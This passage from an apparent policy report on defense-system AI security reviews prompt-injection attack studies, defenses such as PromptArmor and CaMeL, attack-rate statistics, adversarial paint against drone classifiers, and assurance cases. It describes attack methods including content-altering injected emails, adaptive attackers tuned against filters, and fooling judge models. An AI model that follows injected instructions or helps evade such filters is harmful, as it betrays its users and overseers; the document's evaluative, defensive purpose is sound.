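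The figures may overstate the risk to a deployed system, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safety filters and other defenses that Google puts around its models. In a smaller test with those defenses on, their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases within 25 tries. An older public attack tool succeeded in 2. The smaller test used an older Gemini model and a weaker attacker, so it does not show how well the defenses would have protected Argon against the full swarm.

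### Defenses that held up

Some defenses have done well in adaptive tests, mostly those run by their own makers. One example is PromptArmor, which asks an ordinary language model to find and delete injected instructions in a text before the assistant reads it. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *PromptArmor* that with GPT-4.1 doing the checking, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 54.5% without a defense. They then attacked the defended assistant with a program that rewrites attack templates based on what has worked so far, and kept the five best templates. The attack success rate was 0.34%.

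The results also suggest that this attacker was weak. The templates it developed against PromptArmor worked only 37% of the time on an assistant with no defense, compared with 70% for templates it developed against that assistant. So adapting to the defense produced worse attacks, probably because nearly every attempt failed, which left it little to learn from. PromptArmor may still be a strong defense, but this test doesn't establish that.

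In an outside test of PromptArmor, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026, *The Devil is in the Context*) had a language model rewrite 40 AgentDojo cases on which the defense had allowed no attacks. In the new versions, the injected instruction was on the same topic as the user's task, applied only under some condition, and changed the content of the result without changing which tools the assistant used, for example by leaving a bid out of a price comparison. With PromptArmor, 3 of the 40 new attacks (7.5%) succeeded, and the assistant still completed 90% of the users' tasks. With no defense, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded. But these attacks were not tuned against PromptArmor, and no outside team appears to have published a test using attacks that were.

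PIGuard's attack success rates of 6% and 71% show how much a result depends on what the attacker adapts to. The lower rate, 5.57%, comes from *CausalArmor* (2026), which proposes a rival defense. In that test, the attacker could follow the conversation between user and assistant and tailor planted instructions to it, and 88.87% of attacks succeeded without a defense. In the test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker saw PIGuard's confidence score after each try and could search for wordings that lowered it. A supplier who buys a filter is in a position closer to the second attacker's. Even in the test more favorable to it, PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from about 74% to 55%. With CausalArmor, the assistant completed 71% of ordinary tasks, and 3.65% of attacks succeeded.

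He and colleagues also proposed a replacement for the defenses they had broken, as did Derya and Sunar, and both teams attacked their own replacements. The defense from He and colleagues trains the model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request, instead of judging whether a text looks like an attack. Six adaptive attacks against it succeeded at average rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models. Derya and Sunar gave their attacker full knowledge of their new detector, and it reached a 7% success rate using 13 times as much computation as the original attack. These tests are better than most vendors run, but JBShield's makers had also attacked their own defense, so the results need confirmation from someone who wants to break the new defenses.

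The evidence is somewhat better for defenses that don't rely on a model's judgment. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defended setups with more than 20,000 attacks from an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defense that depended on the model protecting itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This supports using SI-15, output filtering, on System A to protect secrets such as contract numbers.

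Progent limits the tools an assistant may use, but one part of it, which updates the rules, relies on a language model. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's makers tested that part with their own adaptive attacks and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

This kind of protection can also interfere with an assistant's work. In the test by Chang and colleagues, CaMeL, which separates the model that plans the work from untrusted text, allowed only 1 of the 40 new attacks, but the assistant completed just 27.5% of its tasks.

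### What developers report about their own models

System A's owner will probably see the vendor's figures long before any independent test. Developers publish these figures in system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. On a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. The rate within 15 attempts was 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

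These figures are useful for choosing between vendors because every model faced the same test. Any comparison has to use the same number of attempts, since the chance of at least one success grows with every try. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan test was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, so a vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three.

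The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser assistant succeeded in 129 test scenarios, again according to Anthropic. Gemini's results are a reason for caution about the word "solved". Kurakin and colleagues write that attacks replayed from Gray Swan's public contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, but their own swarm succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of cases. The low rate on replayed attacks was a poor guide to how a Gemini model would handle new ones. They did not test any Claude model, so Opus 5 might do much better.

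Published figures for jailbreaks are harder to compare. VentureBeat reported that Promptfoo, an outside testing company, got jailbreak success rates of 4.3% at baseline and 78.5% in multi-turn conversations with GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. OpenAI's system card for that model has no equivalent figure. The multi-turn test is more realistic for System A, because a staff member with an account can keep trying for hours.

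None of these figures covers System A itself, with its particular tools, mailbox and filter. The owner can use them to rule out a weak model, but still has to run the 500 attempts in the security plan on a copy of the real assistant.

### Stickers and paint on real objects

System B has to be tested in the physical world. A camera sees a painted pattern from changing distances and angles, in changing light, and the paint rarely matches the attacker's calculated colors exactly. These conditions make evasion harder, but researchers have shown that it can still work.

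Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern designed to work across many different views of the sign. Their classifier labeled it as the other sign they had chosen in every photograph taken in the lab and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. They had full access to the classifier, which the driver of the painted truck does not have.

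Whether 84.8% counts as success depends on the plan. Measured by frames, it's a severe failure of the defense. But System B alerts an analyst whenever it flags a frame, so a truck that fools it in 85% of frames may well be flagged in one of the others. The attacker needs a pattern that works in nearly every frame of a pass, which is why the table defines success over the whole pass. A test that reported only the share of frames would not show this advantage for the defender. An owner could remove the advantage by setting the software to ignore vehicles that show up in only a few frames, to reduce false alarms.

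Du, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested conditions closer to System B's. They printed patterns, placed them on and around real cars, and photographed the cars from above. The patterns significantly reduced the detector's performance. The danger to a drone's classifier is therefore more than theoretical, although results from one detector and one set of cars do not show how often such patterns would fool System B.

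The owner would have to measure that rate with the real drone. Filming ten patterns with 50 passes each, at 100 seconds per pass, would take almost 14 hours. The testers would also need passes over an unpainted truck, because the classifier will sometimes miss that too. They could save time by pasting patterns into recorded video and testing only the best ones with the drone. Pasted patterns keep their exact colors and never get dusty, so the video test would probably make an attack look easier than it is. It would also leave out any trick the testers did not think of, such as a tarpaulin or a load of hay.

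### How a test can mislead

The most common problem is testing with a weak attacker, which can make almost any defense look good. Google tests its own assistant with the strongest attack programs it can make because weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is, according to its *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. An assessor can check for this problem with little effort by running the same attacker against the assistant with the defense switched off. If the attacker fails there too, its failure against the defended assistant is little evidence that the defense works. This check would have raised doubts about the templates that Shi and colleagues used.

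Testers can also reuse a test set until it no longer measures how well a defense works. Developers train their models and filters on public attacks, so the 100 emails from a public collection may include some that the filter's maker has already seen. Shi and colleagues checked for this and found that GPT-4.1 had probably not memorized AgentDojo.

A home-made test set can be just as misleading. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026), an independent developer, tested his own open-source tool. A detector that scored perfectly on attacks he had built himself caught none of the attacks in a new set of 50 business documents, 30 of which contained one. The samples were tiny and the tool is one person's project, but few vendors publish such unfavorable results about their own products.

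A large test set does not help if its attacks are too similar. Chang and colleagues sorted the attacks in nine public test sets by properties such as whether the text is visible to the user and whether the attack has a condition. Most sets covered only a small part of the range, and 13% of the possible pairs of properties appeared in none of them. The owner of System A should therefore check that the test includes attacks that only change the content of an answer, since the supplier would use that kind of attack.

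Scoring errors can raise or lower the measured attack success rate. Many tests use an AI model to judge whether an attack worked, and an attack program rewarded for each success the judge records may learn to fool the judge instead of the target. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack only if the model's very next step called the right tool with almost exactly the right details, so they recorded an attack that worked two steps later as a failure. With System A, the assistant will sometimes leave out a bid by mistake, and the testers need to know how often that happens before they attribute an omission to the supplier's email.

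A defense can also look stronger than it is because of which cases are counted. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) studies guards, which are models that judge whether a text is harmful. Special training cut the share of harmful texts that got past a guard under one kind of attack to about 1%. But that share includes only texts that the guard catches when nobody is attacking it. One guard, Shieldstral, caught just 47% of harmful texts in an ordinary test without attacks, so the calculation left out the other 53%.

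Finally, the testers may have less access than the attacker. The same study found that an adaptive attacker who could see the guard's scores still beat the guard after its special training. Seeing a model's reasoning also helps an attacker. When a weaker Gemini model attacked Argon with 150 tries, Argon resisted in every case if its reasoning was hidden and in 92% of cases if the attacker could read it. For System A, the supplier with a copy of the filter may be able to read a score for every draft, while the assessor, who inherits the filter from the cloud provider, may see only whether each email got through. Before buying the filter, the owner can avoid this with a contract that gives testers its scores, its settings and a private copy.

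## What a measured attack rate says about risk, and whether to require one

Suppose the testers of System A send their best attack email to a copy of the assistant 300 times, and the assistant never leaves out a bid. The owner would like to report an attack success rate of zero. The authorizing official needs to know how high the real rate could still be. The department has to decide whether to require such a number before any official signs an authorization.

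### What a clean run rules out

Let p be the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts in a row all fail is then (1 - p)^n. If p were 1%, 300 attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time, so testers who see 300 failed attempts in a row can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. In general, if every attempt fails, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts in a row, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million.

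The same formula gives the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once. At 1% per attempt, that chance over 100 attempts is 1 - 0.99^100, or 63%. The table combines the two calculations.

| Clean trials | Highest rate still possible (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
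| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

A perfect score in 300 trials therefore doesn't rule out a success rate at which a supplier who sends 100 emails would probably succeed with at least one. The real rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that.

Most tests produce some successful attacks. The security plan for System A allowed the supplier to succeed in 2% of 500 attempts, or ten. If exactly ten succeed, the testers can be 95% confident only that the real rate is below about 3.4%. An assistant with a real rate of 3% would pass this test about one time in nine. For 95% confidence that the real rate is below 2%, no more than four attempts may succeed. The plan therefore has to state whether the 2% limit applies to the rate observed in the test or to the real rate, with 95% confidence.

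Scoring mistakes shift the result too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work mostly from Microsoft Research, give the formula. If a judge recognizes a real success with probability t and wrongly reports a success with probability f, the measured rate is on average

t × p + f × (1 - p).

In their example, attacks on two models actually succeed half the time, and the judge assesses about 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first model and mostly false alarms on the second. When the real rate is low, false alarms can outnumber real successes. A judge with a 1% false alarm rate would report about three successes in 300 trials even if no attack worked. If a judge misses half the real successes, a run of 300 trials with no reported successes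 gives an upper bound of 2% on the attack rate instead of 1%.

### When 500 trials count as ten

The plan for System B called for ten paint patterns with 50 drone passes each. If the classifier catches the truck on all 500 passes, dividing 3 by 500 gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the miss rate. But passes over the same pattern mostly repeat the same test. For any single pattern the testers have only 50 clean trials, so the bound is about 6%. For patterns that nobody painted, they have a sample of only ten. Even if a driver picked a pattern at random from the source the testers used, and all ten tested patterns had failed to fool the classifier, as many as 26% of the patterns from that source might still work. A real driver would instead use whichever pattern did best against a classifier at home.

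Choosing the best attack causes an error in the other direction. Suppose the testers of System A try 300 wordings 20 times each, and every wording really works 5% of the time. The luckiest wording will probably succeed four or five times, so it will appear to work 20% or 25% of the time. The testers can correct for this by sending the email with that wording again in fresh trials and counting only those, which is why the plan includes 500 further attempts.

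### The agent-hijacking study

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute, shows how far this arithmetic can mislead. The institute, a NIST office that tests AI models, has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the updated study carries the new name. Agent hijacking is prompt injection against a model that uses tools.

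The staff tested an assistant built on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. This version resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor. Working with testers from the UK AI Security Institute, the staff then developed new attacks on a random part of the office tasks and measured them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest old one.

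More trials with the old attacks would not have revealed the 81% rate. If an assessor had measured the 11% rate in 300 trials, the usual 95% interval would have run from about 8% to 15%. With 30,000 trials, it would have run from about 10.6% to 11.4%. The interval accounts only for chance variation among attacks like those in the sample. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and messaging tasks, although nobody had tuned them for those tasks, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the particular office.

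CAISI also measured how repeating attacks affects their success rate. It tested five malicious goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to emailing out the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt each to 80% with 25 attempts each.

Independence would predict a much higher figure. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be 0.43^25, less than one in a billion, so practically every attack should have succeeded at least once. The likely explanation is that success rates differed greatly between the five goals, as CAISI found. For example, invented rates of 100%, 95%, 83%, 6% and 1% average 57%. If the attempts on each goal were independent, the average after 25 tries would be 80%, because the three easy goals would reach practically 100% but the two hard ones only about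 79% and 22%. The attempts in the study may therefore have been independent, even though the formula gives the wrong answer when applied to the average rate instead of each goal's own rate.

Claude Opus 4.5's published results follow the same pattern. Its 4.7% rate for one attempt would imply 99% for 100 attempts, but the reported figure was 63%. An official who applied the formula to a vendor's average would have overestimated the danger here.

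An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 4 Argon, attacks succeeded in 13% of cases with 150 tries and 34% with 320. The formula, which assumes later tries are no better than early ones, would have predicted about 26% for 320 tries. Other differences between the two runs may explain part of the gap, but agents that share notes on what nearly worked should do better than agents that try at random.

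### Newer measurements

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured a Chinese open-weight model by a method that takes these lessons into account. For each model they compared, CAISI staff chose the most successful of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack on another set. The scenarios covered four malicious goals, with attacks arriving through email, calendar entries or documents. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

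The staff then ran an automated attacker that wrote new attacks for each model, and plotted the success rate of its best attack so far against the number it had tried. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models and fewer than closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one goal and one entry point, with five runs, and CAISI said only that the model was "probably" more robust than its open-weight rivals. Four months later, Google DeepMind's swarm hijacked GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in 99 of 100 cases. The two results do not conflict, because the models and attackers differed, but an official who had seen only the score of zero on public attacks would have been very surprised by the later result.

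The largest measurement comes from a public contest that the security firm Gray Swan ran with the UK institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack usually counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer, which is what the supplier with the weak bid needs. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

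The low end of that range, 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, is less reassuring when successes are counted by scenario. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on the model, and at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share was 100%. The 0.5% also depends on how much contestants experimented, because Dziemian and colleagues counted every attempt, including those never submitted for judging. A contestant who tried 50 drafts before submitting one good attack would have lowered the model's rate without making the model any safer.

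Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading these rates as a measure of security in real use. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually lack this information, so the conditions favored the attacker. But each attack had only one turn to work, whereas the supplier can send another message if the first fails.

### Reasons to require a number

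*Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, comes close to calling for a required score. It proposes that the department and AI model makers together develop tests that "statistically score quality and accuracy" under the conditions of a particular mission. The government would then accredit models only for specific uses. The piece argues that the department's directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires realistic testing, already sets the right standard.

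The proposal concerns accuracy, and its author does not mention attack success rates. The author argues that the most accurate model protects its users best, and so treats quality and safety as the same thing. The contest data cast doubt on that argument where attacks are concerned. Dziemian and colleagues compared the models' scores on a hard science exam with their attack success rates and found only a weak correlation, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi, so a required accuracy score would not have separated them.

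The idea of accrediting a model for one use at a time carries over better. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen and 8.9% of the time when it called tools, so a combined figure would be of little use to an office that wants the model for one of these jobs.

One argument for requiring a measured attack rate is that it lets people compare models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the models differed sharply and that comparisons can inform people choosing a model, but it does not propose a minimum. For choosing a model, the comparison seems sound, since the order of the models stayed largely stable during the contest and most of them faced between 130 and 160 different attackers. The organizers also hid the models' names from contestants, a useful precaution because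 some sponsors had models in the contest.

Requiring a measured attack rate would also give an official grounds to reject a weak system. The worst model in the contest failed 17 times as often as the best, but the department's list of controls would be the same for both. An official who rejected the worst model today would have no rule to cite when defending the decision, probably to a program office in a hurry.

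Some security claims are made on paper, such as the list of controls that some officials gave GAO instead of test results. If someone has to report an attack rate, along with the number of trials and the attacker, a later test can show that the claim was wrong. Nasr and colleagues already apply a rough standard of this kind when they refuse to call a defense secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day.

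### Objections, and how far they go

There is no agreed definition of the attacker to use when measuring an attack rate. Chouldechova and colleagues make this point most forcefully, although they are writing about research claims, not authorization. They liken careless use of attack rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. In a case they examined, researchers reported a rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The 89% came from sampling 392 answers to each request and picking the one most likely to count as a success, while the 31% came from a single answer. With 392 samples, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

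Chouldechova and colleagues then put forbidden requests to an older model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with its randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a successful attack. The best jailbreak in a large published comparison, also scored over about 50 tries, had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Many of the "harmful" requests in that comparison were not harmful, including one for tips on using dating apps. An official who rejected a model for failing this test would be rejecting it partly for answering harmless requests.

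Even contests on the same platform can allow different attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), about an earlier Gray Swan contest, describes an attack that took several turns of conversation, and the later contest did not allow such attacks. The government has no standard for measuring the security of AI agents. In a January 2026 Federal Register notice, CAISI was still asking the public for ways to do it.

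The office may not be able to settle the matter soon. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the office had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year. Later that month it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but the draft covers uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what people can do, rather than hijacking.

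An owner does not need a national standard to describe the people who might attack one system. The plan for System A already names a supplier who can buy the filter and send email. That answers the objection for a single authorization, but the next office will describe a different attacker, so the two results won't be comparable. Figures from a public contest are easy to compare, but they concern a contestant who can see the whole conversation, which System A's supplier can't.

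Measured attack rates also go out of date. Dziemian and colleagues write that this happens quickly with fixed security tests, and they promised to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had held it six times by August 2026. An authorization can last much longer than a quarter. The remedy is to date each rate and repeat the test whenever the vendor's model or the best attacking model changes. Repeating an automated attack on System A would mostly take computer time, so the need to retest is a weaker objection for language models than for System B, where somebody has to fly the drone again.

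A third worry is that vendors will tune their products to whatever test the department requires. The contest's organizers gave each participating developer the attacks that had worked on its own models, which helps developers improve the models but makes those attacks useless for measuring them later. CAISI keeps its hijacking test private and has its automated attacker write new attacks for each model, which makes tuning harder. A vendor can still prepare for the attacker's general style, and a vendor who fails a secret test has little information to help fix the product. Still, tuning a model until a capable adaptive attacker takes longer to break it probably makes it somewhat safer, which may not be true of training it to resist 100 old emails.

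To show with 95% confidence that a painted truck escapes System B in fewer than 0.1% of passes, the testers would need about 3,000 clean passes. At 100 seconds each, that is 83 hours of flying for one pattern. A looser bound of 10% is more practical, since it takes only 29 clean passes, or about 48 minutes. The America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, writes that a risk-averse culture and fears about security already keep US agencies from deploying AI agents. It does not discuss pass marks, but a strict one could easily make that worse. A strict pass mark could also help, since some of those fears persist because nobody has measured the risk.

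The hardest objection to answer is that there is no accepted way to convert an attack rate into risk to the mission. Suppose System A receives 10,000 outside emails a year and the supplier's best attack works 1% of the time. If one email in 1,000 is an attack, the office faces ten attempts a year and a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. If one in 100 is an attack, it faces 100 attempts and a 63% chance. The official cannot learn from any test of the assistant how many of the emails will be attacks.

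The harm from a successful attack also varies. CAISI found that rates differed widely between its five goals, and argued that a low rate for stealing a user's files would still deserve attention because the consequences are so much worse than those of a harmless email. A single average would hide these differences. Reporting a rate for each goal would avoid this, though the official would still have to judge how much each harm matters. A list of satisfied controls requires the same judgment, because there is no accepted way to convert it into mission risk either, and it gives the official less information.

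### A pass mark, a published result or a cost to the attacker

The objections apply more strongly to some kinds of requirement than to others. A pass mark sets the highest attack success rate, for a stated attacker and goal, at which a system may run. It is the only kind of requirement that stops a weak system by itself, but it is also the kind most affected by the lack of an agreed attacker, because a small change to the test can change whether a system passes. A pass mark suits harm that the office can tolerate occasionally, such as a corrupted price comparison that a clerk can redo. For the leak of a contract file, an owner might want a rate of one in a million, and no office will run the roughly three million trials needed to confirm it. Permissions that stop the assistant from sending mail outside protect against such a leak better than any test of the model.

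A requirement to test and disclose sets no pass mark. The owner must run an adaptive attack and put the result in the file, along with the attacker's access, the tools and AI model used, the number of tries and successes for each goal, the judge's error rates and the date. Chouldechova and colleagues already ask researchers for much of this. Vendors would have less reason to tune their products to the test, and over a few years the department would collect enough results to choose a sensible pass mark, which it cannot do now. However, an official could read that the attack works 80% of the time and still approve the system.

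The remaining option is to require that an attack take a minimum amount of effort, for example that testers using a leading AI model to attack must fail for their first 2,000 tries. Safes are rated in a similar way, by how long they resist tools. CAISI's plots of success against the number of attacks tried are the nearest existing measure for AI models. An effort requirement avoids the confusion between one answer and the best of 392, because every try counts toward the total. But the effort needed falls whenever a better attacking model appears, and it may be high only for the first attacker. In the Gray Swan contest, one participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Anyone who obtained that template could have started from it with almost no effort.

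With System A, the supplier can practice on a copy of the filter all year without risk, but each email to the real office might alert someone. Suppose that each live attempt has a 1% chance of working and a 5% chance of being noticed, after which the staff block the sender. The supplier's chance of succeeding before getting caught is then about 1 in 6, however patient the supplier is. If the staff notice nothing, a patient supplier will eventually succeed. An owner who measured both rates could show the official how much monitoring reduces the risk, which the official couldn't learn from a list of controls or an attack rate alone.

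The objections rule out a single pass mark for the whole department, at least until somebody defines a standard attacker and keeps the definition current. They are much weaker against a requirement to test and disclose, since most of them are reasons to describe the test carefully. The department could impose that requirement on any system that feeds untrusted input to a model, and have each owner write a pass mark for that system into the security plan. The owner should have to do this before the test begins. Otherwise, an owner who finds that 31 of the 500 attempts succeeded will be tempted to set the limit at 7% so that the system passes.

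## Assembling evidence an assessor can accept

The owner of System A now has a measured attack rate to put in the authorization package, next to the security plan, the scan reports and the vendor's documents. Somebody has to work out what this evidence shows as a whole. Even a long package can leave an important question unanswered, and the assessor may not notice, because nothing in the package states the question.

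### What the department asks for

The Department of Defense wants the package to include test results and other records about the model, but has no fixed criteria for what is sufficient. Its general standard is that the evidence should support an official's "reasonable acceptance of mitigation activities and residual risk, if any." It advises model developers to work closely with the authorizing official so that they know exactly what to validate before the model moves to the next phase.

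In practice, an owner asks the official who will sign what evidence is sufficient. The two can then agree on a test before anyone knows the result, but another official may expect different evidence. The department also encourages reciprocity, in which one organization relies on another's evidence to avoid repeating the work. An official who receives System A's package from another base has to decide whether the evidence fits a new use, which is hard without knowing what the first official thought it proved.

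Authorizing officials do not answer for a model's performance, and the department leaves performance expectations to a separate toolkit and to each component's own uses of AI. Testing System B against painted trucks may therefore be nobody's responsibility. The owner should file two figures, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary video and its miss rate against a driver who is trying to hide, and label the miss rate as security evidence.

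### Claims, arguments and defeaters

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Safety engineers have written similar cases for railways and nuclear plants for decades.

System A's log storage is a simple example. The claim is that if a message from the assistant causes trouble, the office can find out up to a year later who asked for it. The evidence is the storage setting and a test in which the assessor retrieves an eleven-month-old entry. The argument is that the assistant logs every message with the user's name and the storage keeps each entry for a year, so the entry will be there. Writing the argument down reveals a gap, because nobody has shown that the assistant logs every message. If its calendar tool sends invitations without logging them, the claim is false even though the storage setting is correct.

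Engineers call a fact like this a defeater, and it can undermine different parts of a case. Suppose the owner claims that strangers cannot give System A orders, citing as evidence that the filter stopped 97 of 100 test emails. An email that got through and changed what the assistant did would contradict the claim itself. If the filter's maker had trained it on the same 100 emails, the evidence would be worthless. If a supplier can reword an email until it gets past a private copy of the filter, the figure of 97 is still accurate but no longer supports the claim. An owner who had to list possible defeaters would probably think of the private copy without running any test.

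### A claims-based framework for the department

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the department evaluate AI systems with assurance cases. Jin works in the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and Kapusta at MITRE, but the framework is a proposal, not department policy.

Every system's case starts with the same top-level claim, that within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks." The developer divides this into smaller claims and decides what evidence each one needs and who will review it. Existing security and safety reports can serve as evidence. Testers then assess the system and developers fix the problems they find, repeating the process until the reviewers accept the case. After the system enters service,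 its owner monitors it and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes, and when an unexpected risk appears.

Kapusta and colleagues describe a problem very close to System B's. A penetration testing team may look only for familiar software flaws, while a safety board confirms that a robot's machinery is reliable. Neither checks whether altered input can make the model misread its surroundings, so both find the system acceptable.

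The framework would probably expose this gap in System B. One of the smaller claims would be that the analyst learns of vehicles on the road, including those whose drivers do not want to be seen. When the owner looked for evidence, they would find that the accuracy figures cover only ordinary drivers and the penetration test covers only the ground station. The owner would then know, before the assessor arrives, that no document supports the claim. Someone could complete a list of controls without noticing that this evidence is missing.

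But an owner could also avoid the problem by limiting the scope to unaltered vehicles in daylight. The claim would then be true, and an official who read only the claim would learn nothing about paint. Kapusta and colleagues don't set acceptable levels of risk or performance, and they let developers establish the criteria reviewers use to express confidence. They define a system as "assured" when the relevant people have sufficient confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it. A weak case could meet that definition if busy reviewers accepted it. They call for rigorous attack testing but don't require developers to list what would defeat each claim. Such a list would make a weak case harder to accept.

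Either side of the wider dispute could use the framework. An official satisfied with documented risk could accept a case in which the developer admits that the classifier misses painted trucks and explains why the mission is worth the risk, while one who wants measured robustness could insist on a miss rate for the same claim. The framework lets the developer choose the evidence and does not rank the options, so officials also need to know how strong a claim each kind can support.

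### What each kind of evidence can support

The first five rows of the table are ordered roughly from the weakest to the strongest evidence for a claim about resisting attack. The rank of an operating record depends on whether anyone would notice a failure.

| Evidence | What it can support | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor statement | The vendor has made a promise and may have to answer for it | The vendor tested a different setup or used weak attacks |
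| Document review | The owner chose a safeguard and planned its settings | The safeguard runs as planned and lets the attack through |
| Static test | The safeguard stops attacks that the testers already had | An attacker rewords one of them |
| Independent adaptive test | An attacker with a stated budget and access succeeded at a measured rate | A better attacker, more tries or a new model |
| Proof within a stated bound | No attack inside the bound can succeed | An attack outside the bound, or software that differs from the proof |
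| Operating record | The system has coped with the attackers it has met so far | Failures that nobody noticed, or an attacker who has not tried yet |

A claim doesn't always need the strongest kind of evidence. A document review and one quick test are enough to confirm how long logs are stored. Some facts, such as what data a vendor used to train its model, may be available only from the vendor. A mathematical proof is better than any number of trials for attacks within its bound, but a modest test is more useful for attacks outside it. For System B, the owner might use a proof for a single patch covering 2% of the picture and drone flights to test larger areas of paint.

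A year without a known incident is weak evidence of security if staff miss most attacks. If System A's staff notice only one in 20 doctored price comparisons, there is still a 36% chance that they would notice none of 20 in a year (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). A year without a contract file in the outgoing mail log is much better evidence that none left by email, because any that did would appear in the log.

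### Claiming that an injected model cannot do X

No available evidence can show that System A's model always resists prompt injection. The owner can instead assume that an injection will succeed and claim that the assistant still cannot do some particular thing, such as send a contract file outside the office.

An assessor can use ordinary methods to check the claim that the assistant cannot send email outside the organization. The assessor reads the permissions of the assistant's account, asks the mail administrator who can change them, and tries to send an outside message from the account. Because the mail server applies a fixed rule, one refusal is much stronger evidence that the next attempt will fail than it would be if a language model had made the decision. The assessor still has to look for other ways the assistant could send information out. For example, if it can invite outside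 guests to a meeting, it could put a contract's text in the invitation.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses a test that suits this kind of claim. Instead of trying to persuade the model to misbehave, the testers inserted the malicious tool call directly, as if an injection had already worked, and checked whether the surrounding software blocked it. The result depends mainly on that software, so the owner would not have to repeat the whole test each time a vendor replaced the model or a stronger attacker appeared. Testers still need the usual comparison run with the defense off, because one attack, which aimed to remove a user, failed even then.

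Limiting what an assistant can do is an approach that extends beyond any single product. Willison's (2025) blog post *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other institutions. Their designs give up an agent's ability to solve arbitrary tasks in exchange for better protection against injection.

### How CaMeL limits an injection

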